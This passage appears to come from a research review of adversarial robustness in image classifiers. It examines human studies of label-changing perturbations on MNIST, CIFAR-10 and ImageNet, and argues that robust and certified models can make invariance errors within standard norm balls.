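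*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for studies of altered photographs, gives the most detailed recent guidance. Participants rate how real or modified an image looks on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Each person sees 50 real images, 50 altered ones and six attention checks, which takes about 18 minutes. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their data and found that the groups' average ratings had a standard deviation below 0.04 points, so they recommend 50 participants per attack, at a total cost of about £215.

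The study may have to recruit many more people than will finish it. In their first experiment, only 74 of 128 recruits finished without failing a check. A study of grey digits wouldn't need their test for colour blindness, but a comprehension test and attention checks would be just as useful. They also recommend a statistical model that accounts for each participant rating many images and seeing a different random selection. The MNIST studies report simple percentages, which don't account for either.

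The recommended sample size does not apply directly to a study of label changes, which needs many answers for each image. It is enough to estimate an average rating over thousands of images, but each image may then receive only one or two ratings. *SCOOTER* and *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), which found that pixel norms poorly match the point where people first notice a change, both measure whether people see a difference, not whether they would name the image differently. A 3 on a grey background looks obviously modified but is still a 3, while a 3 cleanly redrawn as a 5 may look untouched.

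Fazlija and colleagues' advice on testing for equivalence is more directly relevant, because someone choosing a radius usually wants to show that changes within it leave the label alone. Finding no significant difference between altered and unaltered digits does not show this, since a small study could easily miss one. Researchers should choose in advance the largest difference they would accept, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. For digits, this could be a drop of two percentage points in how often people give the original label. The result would apply only to the kinds of changes tested, so random noise at 0.4 could easily pass even though a person with a pixel editor can change the label of most digits at the same radius.

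## How robust and certified MNIST models label the altered digits

People saw a new digit in 55 of the images altered under L0, in 21 of those altered under L-infinity at 0.3, and in 37 of those altered at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran six existing models on these images and counted how often each model also gave the new label. All six classify 99% of unaltered digits correctly. One is an undefended ResNet-18, a standard image network. The other five use some defence:

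- L0 Sparse, which Bafna and colleagues published in 2018, uses a sparse Fourier transform. It describes an image by a few wave patterns, so a handful of altered pixels has little influence.
- ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), by Schott and colleagues, has a separate generative network for each digit and picks the digit whose network best reproduces the image.
- Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.
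- L-infinity PGD is the model that Mądry and colleagues trained on worst-case changes of up to 0.3.
- L2 PGD comes from the same kind of training with a limit on L2 distance.

The table shows how often each model agrees with people, alongside ordinary robust accuracy where Schott and colleagues measured it. Their undefended network was not the ResNet-18, and they did not test L0 Sparse or L2 PGD.

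| Model | Robust accuracy, L0, 12 pixels | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement, L0 digits | Agreement, 0.3 digits | Agreement, 0.4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19% | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | – | – | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 82% | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 78% | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| L-infinity PGD | 0% | 88% | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| L2 PGD | – | – | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

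A star means that the change exceeds what the defence is meant to withstand. L-infinity PGD is meant to withstand changes only up to 0.3, so its mistakes at 0.4 do not break the defence. Neither do its mistakes on L0 digits, where single pixels can go from black to white. Starred results still show how a model responds to a meaningful change, but only unstarred results count as attacks on it.

In every column, the undefended network's labels match people's labels more often than any defended model's do. Binary-ABS and L-infinity PGD, the two models with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3, gave the new label to none of the 21 digits altered at that radius.

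Robust accuracy predicts the rest of the ordering poorly. Under L0, ABS has 78% robust accuracy and L-infinity PGD has 0%, yet their labels match human labels almost equally often (58% and 56%). Under L-infinity at 0.3, ABS is nearly as easy to attack as an undefended network, but its labels match human labels on only 14% of the digits.

ABS may miss the new digit because it scores each class largely by the squared pixel distance between the image and that class's best reconstruction. Suppose an attack at 0.3 fades an old stroke from 1 to 0.7 and raises a new one from 0 to 0.3. Each of these pixels has a squared distance of 0.09 from its value in the old digit and 0.49 from its value in the new one. At 0.4, the distances are 0.16 and 0.36, so the old digit still fits better. A model like this can miss the new digit without being robust to other changes of the same size. L0 changes can replace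 a pixel completely, which may be why ABS does much better on digits altered this way.

A model that disagrees with people may have kept the old label, which is an invariance error, or chosen a third digit, which is a different kind of mistake. The percentages in the table therefore only bound the rate of invariance errors on these digits.

### Why the attack at 0.3 looks stronger than the one at 0.4

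Five of the six models agree with people less often at 0.3 than at 0.4, and so does ABS by a small margin. The smaller limit on pixel changes seems to do more damage because the table covers only the digits for which the attack changed the label people gave. Tramèr and colleagues explain that, among these digits, a smaller change to the pixels is less likely to change the model's prediction.

Out of 100 digits per attack, the attack at 0.4 causes more mistakes than the one at 0.3, but a smaller share of its successful images fool the models. The L-infinity PGD model missed all 21 label changes at 0.3 and 31 of the 37 at 0.4. The undefended network missed 14 of the 21 and 18 of the 37.

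### Twenty-one digits and a baseline that moved

At 0.3, the undefended network labelled seven of the 21 digits correctly (33%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 55%. For a model that labelled none correctly, the interval is 0% to about 15%. Both models were tested on the same digits, so their results differed on exactly seven, all in favour of the undefended network. If the two were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about 1.6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁷).

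Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between this undefended network and Binary-ABS or L-infinity PGD. It could still plausibly explain the gap with ABS, which got three digits right, and with L0 Sparse, which got four.

The calculation takes the undefended network as given, and the choice of network turns out to matter a great deal. In the 2019 workshop version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues reported much lower agreement for their baseline:

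| Model | L0 digits, 2019 | L0 digits, 2020 | 0.3 digits, 2019 | 0.3 digits, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 54% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 38% | 0% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 58% | 0% | 14% |
| L-infinity PGD | 56% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 PGD | 27% | 27% | 5% | 5% |

The results at 0.3 with the 2019 baseline show no sign that robustness makes a model worse. The undefended network missed every label change, and the only correct answer came from a robust model. On the L0 digits, ABS and L-infinity PGD did slightly better than the baseline, while Binary-ABS missed about four more of the 55 digits than the baseline did. Only L0 Sparse and L2 PGD did much worse.

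The 2020 paper calls its undefended model a ResNet-18 and the 2019 paper calls it only a baseline, so a different network probably explains most of the shift. The 2020 text also gives a range of 57% to 80% for "baseline classifiers" on the L0 digits, although its table lists only one baseline. A new baseline can't explain why ABS and L0 Sparse also improved at 0.3, by three and four digits.

The scores of robust models at 0.3 are fairly stable between versions, but whether they do worse than undefended models depends on which undefended model they are compared with. Ordinary training does not determine whether a network responds to a faint new stroke, so two networks with the same test accuracy may differ on this. Being easy to attack evidently does not make a network respond to the changes that people notice. The 2019 baseline responded to none of the 21 changes, although Schott and colleagues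 report that an L-infinity change of just 0.08 was typically enough for an attacker to switch the prediction of their own undefended network.

### A partial replication on hand-made digits

Rauter and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture. They trained a small network in the ordinary way, then made a second version robust through adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. They tested both on the 100 hand-made digits that Tramèr and colleagues had published.

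| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered digits | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.3 | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| Agreement with people on hand-made digits | 80.0% | 57.9% |

Agreement drops by about 22 percentage points. With 100 digits, the 95% intervals are roughly 71% to 87% and 48% to 67%, so chance variation between digits is unlikely to explain the drop. Accuracy on unaltered digits falls by less than four points, which is too little to explain it either.

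These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the hand-made set includes digits whose label did not change. If half of the set comes from each radius, the published success rates imply that people saw a new digit in 13 images at 0.3 and 44 at 0.4, or 57 in all. A model that always kept the original label would then score about 43%. To reach their actual scores, the ordinary network must have given the new label to at least 37 of the 57 changed digits, and the robust network to at least 15 of them.

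This supports the 2020 result over the 2019 one, since adversarial training lowered agreement in an otherwise unchanged network. But it is only a partial replication, because it reused the original study's digits, which one person had drawn, and compared a single pair of networks. Rauter and colleagues ask for tests on other datasets and more complex networks.

### Evidence that robust models can be closer to people

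Other experiments favour robust models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte. They generated "controversial" images, each optimised to make two models confidently choose different classes. When one model was undefended and the other adversarially trained, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the image.

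This is compatible with the results on altered digits. An optimiser can push an undefended network towards almost any label through changes that mean nothing to people, so a contest of this kind exposes the network's sensitivity errors. Tramèr and colleagues made their digits without using any model, to test whether a model's label changes when people's labels do. The undefended network's 80% agreement on L0 digits therefore doesn't make it safe, because an attacker could add a small further change to one of those digits and change the network's prediction.

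Reznik and colleagues repeated the contest with robust classifiers of photographs. They made 1,008 images with a generative network and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes that the models had picked. Classifiers matched people's choices only about half of the time on images they had helped to create, largely because the two models in a contest give opposite answers and only one can match any given choice. The results from 17 other robust classifiers are more informative. These classifiers matched people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The experiment had no undefended models and no norm balls, so it shows a gap between robust models and people but not whether robustness training widened it.

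It also matters which layer of the network is examined. Engstrom and colleagues (2019), cited by Tramèr and colleagues, found it hard to make two images that have different true labels but nearly the same class scores in a robust model. Such collisions are common in the internal layers of ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues treat this as a separate question because they study the final prediction under limited changes to the image. A robust network's class scores may well change when a 3 is turned into a 5, but not enough to give 5 the highest score.

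### Training at larger and larger radii

The six models differ in architecture and training as well as in robustness. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained networks with the same architecture and ten-pass schedule, changing only the radius. One series of these networks used L-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4, with radius 0, which is ordinary training, as the baseline.

The second series was meant to show the effect of L0 robustness. PGD needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count of altered pixels doesn't, so this series limited the L1 distance instead, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The radii ran from 0 to 15. A radius of 15 lets an attacker turn 15 pixels from black to white, or change 30 pixels by half as much.

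In both series, networks trained at larger radii matched human labels less often on the label-changing digits. The one exception was the L-infinity network trained at 0.4, which did slightly better than some others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

The networks trained at small radii were trained to keep their predictions constant only for changes of up to 0.1 or 0.2, while the altered digits use the full 0.3 or 0.4. Many L0 digits probably also differ from their originals by more than the training covered. A typical one differs in 25 pixels, each by more than 0.5, so its L1 distance from the original is between 12.5 and 25. That distance will usually be near the top of the range, because most MNIST pixels are almost black or white, and this puts the digit outside even the largest L1 ball.

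Invariance therefore seems to extend beyond the training radius, whereas robustness does not. A network trained at 0.3 has no robust accuracy at 0.4, but one trained at 0.2 misses more label changes at 0.3 and above than an undefended network does. A network can have no robust accuracy at a given radius and still make invariance errors there, because robust accuracy requires the prediction to stay the same under every change in the ball, while an invariance error requires it to stay the same only under the particular change that redraws the digit.

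The series is better evidence than the six-model table that robustness training itself lowers agreement, because its undefended network has the same design as the others. However, all the networks in a series are tested on the same few dozen digits. A peculiarity of those digits would affect every point on the curve, so a steady trend across many radii is less convincing than it would be on fresh images. Small differences, such as the one between radii of 0 and 0.1, are especially hard to establish when one digit out of 21 changes the result by almost five percentage points.

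### A certified model that keeps the old label

For the models so far, measured robust accuracy depends on which attacks researchers have tried. The certified model by Zhang and colleagues has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy. Early in training, they use a bound that is tighter than plain intervals. It encloses each uncertain step of the network between two straight lines and works backwards from the class scores to the pixels. They then gradually switch to the intervals, which take less computation and work better at large radii. At ε = 0.4, their best model has a verified error of 12.06%, and a 200-step PGD attack found errors on 9.47% of test digits. The share of digits on which the prediction matches the original label throughout the norm ball therefore lies between 87.9% and 90.5%.

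Tramèr and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 87%. They ran the pretrained model on all 100 digits from their automated attack at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. The model gave 96 of them their original test label. It matched the labels people gave on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

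Most of the model's mistakes are on digits that people relabeled. People changed the label of 37 of the 100 automated images, while the model kept the original label on 96. At most 63 of those 96 can be images whose label people also kept, so at least 33 are digits that people now call something else. The two published figures for how often the model agreed with people differ, but this hardly matters. If they agreed on 63 images, the model gave the new label to at most two of the 37, and if they agreed on 60, it gave the new label to none.

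The hand-made attack changed people's labels on 88% of the digits, so a model that always gave the original label would be right on the remaining 12%. Tramèr and colleagues correctly describe 12% as no better than chance for ten classes, but the score does not mean the model is guessing. Likewise, 63% is the share of automated images to which people still gave the original label. The agreement figures for this model mostly reflect how good the attacker was at redrawing digits, and an attacker who succeeded every time would have brought the score down to about zero.

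We can also use the certificate to estimate how common the errors are among test digits in general. As derived earlier, the rate of invariance errors is at least the certified accuracy plus the share of digits with a label-changing image in the ball, minus 100%. The estimates below are ranges because people judged a limited number of digits.

| Radius and attack | Certified accuracy | Digits with a label-changing image | Minimum rate of invariance errors |
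|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, by hand | 87% | 88% | 75% (63% to 81%) |
| 0.4, automated | 87% | 37% | 24% (15% to 34%) |
| 0.3, by hand | 93% | 26% | 19% (9% to 33%) |

At a radius of 0.4, about three quarters of test digits have a nearby image that people read as another digit but the model provably labels as the original. The automated attack alone would give a minimum of only 24%, because the bound assumes the worst case, that people relabelled all the uncertified digits. At the more usual radius of 0.3, where the same method certifies 93% of digits, the minimum is about one in five. That estimate depends on 13 successful edits by one person.

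### Why the proof is right and its usual reading is wrong

The proof shows that f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball, where y is the label of the original digit, and the experiment does not contradict this.

The proof guarantees accuracy, meaning that f(x′) = O(x′), the label people give to x′, only if O(x′) = y throughout the ball. People usually read the result as a guarantee of accuracy, but the human study shows that this condition is false for most digits at 0.4. Zhang and colleagues call their verified error a guaranteed upper limit on test error under any L-infinity change within the radius. This is correct if "error" means departing from the original label, as it does in their field, but not if it means disagreeing with people about the altered image.

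Proving tighter bounds cannot fix this, because certifying more digits forces more invariance errors. Zhang and colleagues reduced the verified error at radius 0.4 from the previous best of 15.01% to 12.06%. If people can see a new digit somewhere in the ball for 88% of test digits, this improvement raised the minimum rate of invariance errors, which the benchmark does not measure, from about 73% to 76%.

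The certified result is also the most reliable of the model comparisons, because it doesn't depend on an undefended baseline. It rests on the proof and on people's labels for the altered digits. The effect on the hand-made set is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

### Was the radius simply too large?

An obvious objection is that a radius of 0.4 was too large, since a person with a pixel editor can turn most digits into others within it. A model trained to ignore such changes has done what its designers asked. On this view, the experiments show that the specification was wrong, and the remedy is a smaller radius, which fits Jacobsen and colleagues' advice to set radii carefully.

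For certificates, I think the objection is correct wherever all the images in the smaller ball have the same label. At a radius of 0.1, strokes have a brightness of at least 0.9 and the background at most 0.1, so it is hard to see how an ordinary digit could become another. Zhang and colleagues' method certifies almost 98% of test digits at that radius.

The usual interpretation of a certificate at 0.1 is probably right for most digits, but this is a judgement about contrast, because people were tested only at 0.3 and 0.4.

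In the series tested by Tramèr and colleagues, even networks trained at small radii label the altered digits less accurately than an undefended network does. This should not happen if the only problem were that the norm ball is too large. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that even cautious robustness training causes excessive invariance, and that aiming for robustness to norm-bounded changes "may be inherently futile" as a route to robustness in general.

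The reply answers only part of the objection. When a network trained at 0.1 misses a label change of size 0.3, the altered image lies outside the ball the network was trained on. The mistake is a side effect of the training and does not show that the smaller ball contains any label-changing images. The size of this side effect also depends on the undefended network in the series, and the two versions of the study show how much such networks can vary.

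These results do not support the stronger conclusion about futility. As in the one-pixel example, training at a radius below the class-change distance allows such mistakes but does not require them. The errors must therefore come from how the networks learn to meet the objective, and a different training method might avoid them.

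## Label-changing perturbations in natural photographs

The usual L-infinity radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A change that small could hardly turn one black-and-white digit into another. Photographs are more vulnerable because many of their details have low contrast. In an evenly bright patch of fur, lightening some pixels by 8/255 and darkening others by the same amount draws a line with a contrast of 16/255, about 6% of the full range. That may be enough to suggest an ear or a beak in a blurry 32-by-32-pixel picture.

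### A human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images

The most direct evidence about the CIFAR-10 radius comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a large network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and attacked it at radius 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network kept the original label on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images and the attack fooled it on the other 2,629, so its robust accuracy was 73.71%, the best at the time.

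Three members of the research team then labelled all 2,629 attacked images at their own pace. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the clean version of every image, always after the attacked one. GPT-4 was a fourth labeller for the attacked images.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. One such image originally showed a horse, and the attack made it look like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" and the other invalid images, which show no clear object, "ambiguous".

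| Result of the attack | Test images | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network kept the original label | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network fooled, image still valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network fooled, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network fooled, image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

Only the deceptive images are label-changing and count towards the class-change distance ε*(x), because the oracle assigns no label to an ambiguous image. The study therefore suggests that at least about one in 35 balls of the standard CIFAR-10 radius contains a label-changing image.

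This estimate is rough. It relies on only three people, who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study, and its rule for validity ignores how people read the clean images. The network's accuracy on clean images was 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before the attack, and some of those may be hard for people too. People's average accuracy on the 2,629 images was about 64% after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% lower than on the clean versions, which puts clean accuracy at about 85% if the drop is relative, or 89% if it is in percentage points. So some of the 727 images were probably unclear from the start.

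Other features of the study make the estimate too low. People saw at most one altered image from each ball, generated to fool a network, and none from the balls around the 7,371 images on which the attack failed. A search for images that change the label people give could succeed in many more balls, just as a person with a pixel editor did better than the automated attack on MNIST.

### When the network's new answer is correct

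The network changed its answer on each deceptive image, and people agreed with the new answer. The benchmark still counts the new answer as an error, so these images are evidence that the norm ball is too large for some photographs and that the benchmark penalises correct answers.

The images that people assigned to a new class are not invariance errors, because the network's prediction changed as well. This study could not have found invariance errors, in which people would assign a new class but the prediction stays the same, because AutoAttack searches for images that change the prediction.

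The lower bound derived earlier does not imply any invariance errors here either. If 2.8% of the balls contain a label-changing image, all of them could be among the 26.3% that count toward the network's robust error. Invariance errors would become unavoidable only if robust accuracy rose above 97.2%, whereas they were already unavoidable for the certified MNIST model at a radius of 0.4. This fits the view of Tramèr and colleagues that the tradeoff is not yet apparent on complex vision tasks because nobody can train sufficiently robust models for them.

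A network may still make avoidable invariance errors, and robustness training could encourage them. Bartoldson and colleagues show one photograph of a horse after the weaker, ten-step attack they use in training. People may see a dog, a horse or something in between, but the training label is still "horse". A network that fits many such examples learns to ignore the features that make the animal look like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this result as preliminary and do not estimate how many training images are affected.

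### Whether 90% is a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of the attacked test images. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that did not fool the network, and they use people's average score for the other 2,629. GPT-4 scored 44% on those 2,629 images, which gives it 85.31% overall by the same method.

The 90.46% is human accuracy on images that the attack optimised against a network, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore doesn't measure human robust accuracy, which would require the image in each ball that a person is most likely to misclassify. Human accuracy would presumably be lower if an attacker could optimise images against a person.

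They also trained hundreds of networks of different sizes and fitted formulas for how the loss falls as the network and the dataset grow. Under one formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% with unlimited data of perfect quality. They take the match with the human estimate as support for both figures, but the match depends on the choice of formula. Two of their formulas give minimum losses of 0.48 and 0.52, which their conversion from loss to accuracy turns into 89.8% and 86.8%. Both results are far beyond the range in which they could check the conversion.

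Bartoldson and colleagues' explanation for the ceiling is also incomplete. They argue that networks, like people, must fail on invalid images except by chance, but this is true only of networks that respond to the same changes as people. If a network still labeled the redrawn horse a horse, the benchmark would count that as correct, just as the certified MNIST model got credit for keeping old digit labels. The CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart for some classifier to be perfectly robust on all of them.

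The robust accuracy of networks is still well below 90%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 98 models listed for this test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The best has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. It applies a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) to an already trained network, apparently the one from the human study, since the architecture and the starting accuracy of 93.68% are the same. Its robust accuracy is only about 1.6 points higher than that of the network in the human study. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

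The *MeanSparse* method removes small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. This could raise robust accuracy by removing noise, details that people would use, or both. The benchmark score cannot show which of these explains a gain.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the 727 invalid images from the test, which raises their network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but the list of dropped images comes from an attack on a single network, and an attack on another network might make different images invalid.

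Another option is to score each attacked image by the label that people give it. Counting the 284 deceptive images as correct would raise the network's score from 73.7% to about 76.5%. That score may be too high, because the same ball could contain another image that fools the network but not people. A proper score would need an attack that searches only among images whose human label is known, but nobody can compute that label automatically.

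### Larger changes to ImageNet photographs

There is good evidence that modest changes to ImageNet photographs can change the class people see, but these changes are larger than the usual training radii. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks to design changes and then tested them on people. They took photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and crab, and used projected gradient descent to push each one away from its class or towards a chosen new one. The "guide" network that supplied the gradients was either undefended or adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 1, 3 or 10.

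The participants were 119 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then picked one of the nine classes. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

Changes designed using the undefended network barely affected people's answers. When the changes were designed using the network trained at radius 3, with an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the changes were designed to produce a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, with the same budget, had no measurable effect.

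The 60% rate at which viewers picked the target class is much stronger evidence of label changes than the 90% rate at which they missed the original class. Viewers could not answer "none of these", so they had to guess when a picture was unreadable, and a random guess among nine classes misses the original 89% of the time. Unreadable pictures could therefore explain the 90%, but not the 60%, because random guesses would match the target class only about 11% of the time.

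Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this more simply by replacing the main object in two ImageNet photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Random noise of the same L2 length is imperceptible in both photographs, but a model that ignored every change of that length would also ignore the replaced objects. Tramèr and colleagues point out that any dataset with small objects has this problem, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

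To compare these budgets, suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels, the size Gaziv and colleagues used, with three colour values per pixel. Changing all three of a pixel's values by half their range adds 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to the squared L2 distance. The table shows how many pixels could change this much within each budget, and how large the change would be if spread evenly over the whole image.

| L2 distance | Example | Pixels repainted, out of 50,176 | Same distance spread evenly |
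|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual training radius | 12 | 2/255 |
| 19 | Goldfinch to pineapple | 481 | 12/255 |
| 22 | Hermit crab to strawberry | 645 | 14/255 |
| 30 | Main budget in the human study | 1,200 | 20/255 |
| 130 | Typical distance between two photographs | about 22,500 | 85/255 |

A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, but it is ten times the usual training radius. It is enough to repaint a patch of about 35 by 35 pixels, whereas a budget of 3 is enough for only a dozen pixels. Gaziv and colleagues found that people start choosing the target class more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, which is three times the guide model's training radius.

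These images are outside the standard L-infinity balls too. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of 6.1, so a change with an L2 length of 19 or more cannot fit in an L-infinity ball of radius 4/255. The ImageNet results therefore show that ε*(x) is fairly small for many photographs, but not that it is below the radii in common use.

Tramèr and colleagues cite two L-infinity results that also involve larger radii. Co and colleagues (2018) found that a patterned change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet radius, can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Sharif and colleagues (2018) found that changes of 25/255 on CIFAR-10, about three times the usual radius, reliably fool human labellers. These results matter most for researchers who train CIFAR-10 models at 16/255 or, in a few cases, 32/255.

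Whether a perturbation changes the label people give an image depends as much on how the attack chooses it as on its size. Random noise and perturbations designed with undefended networks don't change people's labels at budgets where perturbations designed with a robust network can. Benchmarks should therefore produce more invalid images as the models under test become more robust, because the perturbations that still fool a robust model increasingly resemble features of another class. A low rate of invalid images in an attack on a weak model would be little evidence that the norm ball contains few of them.

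### Noticing a change and seeing a new class

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. People mostly missed changes of 1/255 but recognised most of the images changed by 4/255 or more. At 8/255, they succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Redgrave and Czajka suggest that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. That is a reasonable concern when a human operator checks the images. But their participants never said what kind of bird they saw, so this study, like *SCOOTER*, does not show whether any labels changed.

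The conditions also made changes easier to notice than they would be in normal use. Participants first saw examples of clean and altered images. Each then judged one clean and four altered versions of each of ten photographs, 50 images in total. They could therefore compare an altered bird with other versions of the same bird, which an operator who sees a single picture cannot do.

A radius small enough that people cannot notice the change would probably also preserve labels, because people who see no difference have no reason to change their answer. Based on the bird study, that radius would be around 1/255 or 2/255. But a larger radius can still preserve every label, so this rule could be much stricter than necessary. To find where labels change, researchers have to ask people to name the object. Most people could not reliably identify 200 species of birds even in clean photographs, so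 the oracle would have to be a panel of experts.

### What robust networks treat as the same

On MNIST, adversarially trained and certified models often kept an image's original label after people had switched to a new one. Several studies of photographs seem to suggest the opposite, finding that robust networks ignore fewer of the differences that matter to people.

In the study by Engstrom and colleagues mentioned earlier, images with different true labels but nearly equal class scores were hard to find for robust networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a related result by Feather and colleagues (2023), who made images that match a network's internal response to a natural photograph. Images matched at the top layers of ordinary networks were unintelligible to people, who recognised those from adversarially trained networks much more often.

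Tausani and colleagues then searched much further from the original photograph. Their method looks for an image that keeps the network's output for one class, such as cups, close to its original value while differing as much as possible from the original at a chosen stage of the network. That stage can be the raw pixels, a middle layer or a deep layer. A generative network trained on natural images produces the candidates, and an evolutionary algorithm selects among them.

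In one test on a robust network, the resulting images were at an average L2 distance of 271 from their starting points, about twice the typical distance between two photographs. The class output still fell by only a third.

Twenty-five people sorted such images into 12 classes. They recognised the class more often in images from a robust network than in images from an ordinary one, whichever stage the search had used. The gap was largest for changes to the raw pixels and shrank in deeper layers, as images from the robust network became harder to recognise and those from the ordinary network became easier.

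The robust networks in this comparison were trained on L2 perturbations. For a network trained on L-infinity perturbations, the images stayed recognisable at every depth or became easier to recognise, but that test measured recognisability with other robust networks rather than people. The generative network is also biased toward natural-looking images, so the method probably misses many meaningless images that ordinary networks would accept.

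### The set of images a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the network's confidence in, for example, "cat", until it passes 90%. They then measure how many independent directions the samples vary in. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

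d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so d is at most 3,072. For an ordinary network with no robust accuracy, d was about 3,060. For the most robust networks it was about 250, and for the natural images in a class it was about 10. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower d. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robust networks accept a much smaller set of images for each class, but that this set is still far larger than the one people would accept.

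The samples support this. Almost all looked like noise, even for networks with a robust accuracy of 43%. A few showed recognisable animals, but only for the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, for instance, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable.

The measured gap probably exaggerates the difference between ordinary and robust networks, for two reasons. First, the search stops as soon as confidence passes 90%. An ordinary network reaches that level after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are still nearly random, and random noise varies in almost all 3,072 directions. A high value of d therefore partly reflects how easily small changes sway the network. Second, the 90% threshold is harder for a robust network to reach. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks have only 60% to 70%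 confidence on the test photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often have at least 95%. A 90% cutoff therefore excludes many real photographs that a robust network labels correctly.

Neither problem affects the observation that robust networks still classify noise as animals with high confidence. A network can therefore do well on the standard benchmark while being invariant to nearly everything that distinguishes a cat from noise.

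### How both sets of results can be true

The experiments that seem to disagree measure different things.

| Measurement | Images considered | Robust networks compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Final label on altered MNIST digits | Small changes that give people a new class | Keep the old label more often |
| Pairs with nearly equal class scores | Any two images with different true labels | Have fewer such pairs |
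| Images that preserve one class output | Very large changes | Preserve it on images that people recognise more often |
| Images accepted with 90% confidence | Every possible image | Accept a smaller set |

The MNIST experiment concerns the classifier's decisions near a particular image, and adversarial training acts directly on those decisions. The other experiments either search far outside any norm ball or look at scores and features instead of the final label.

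A network can be less invariant overall and still ignore more of the meaningful changes in a ball, as an invented example shows. Suppose pictures vary along a single scale from 0 to 100. People see a cat from 40 to 50 and a dog from 50 to 60, and cannot label anything else. An ordinary network is confident everywhere, but its prediction switches between "cat" and "dog" at every unit of the scale. A robust network confidently predicts "cat" from 38 to 52 and "dog" from 52 to 62, and is unsure elsewhere.

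The ordinary network labels 50 units of the scale "cat", and the robust network labels only 14. Over the whole input space, the robust network's labels are much closer to people's. A ball of radius 4 around a cat picture at 48 runs from 44 to 52, and people see a dog between 50 and 52. The robust network labels all the pictures between 50 and 52 "cat", while the ordinary network labels half of them "dog". The robust network therefore does worse on the pictures that change class inside the ball. The ordinary network does better there only because its label changes constantly along the scale, which also makes it label half of the real cats in the ball "dog".

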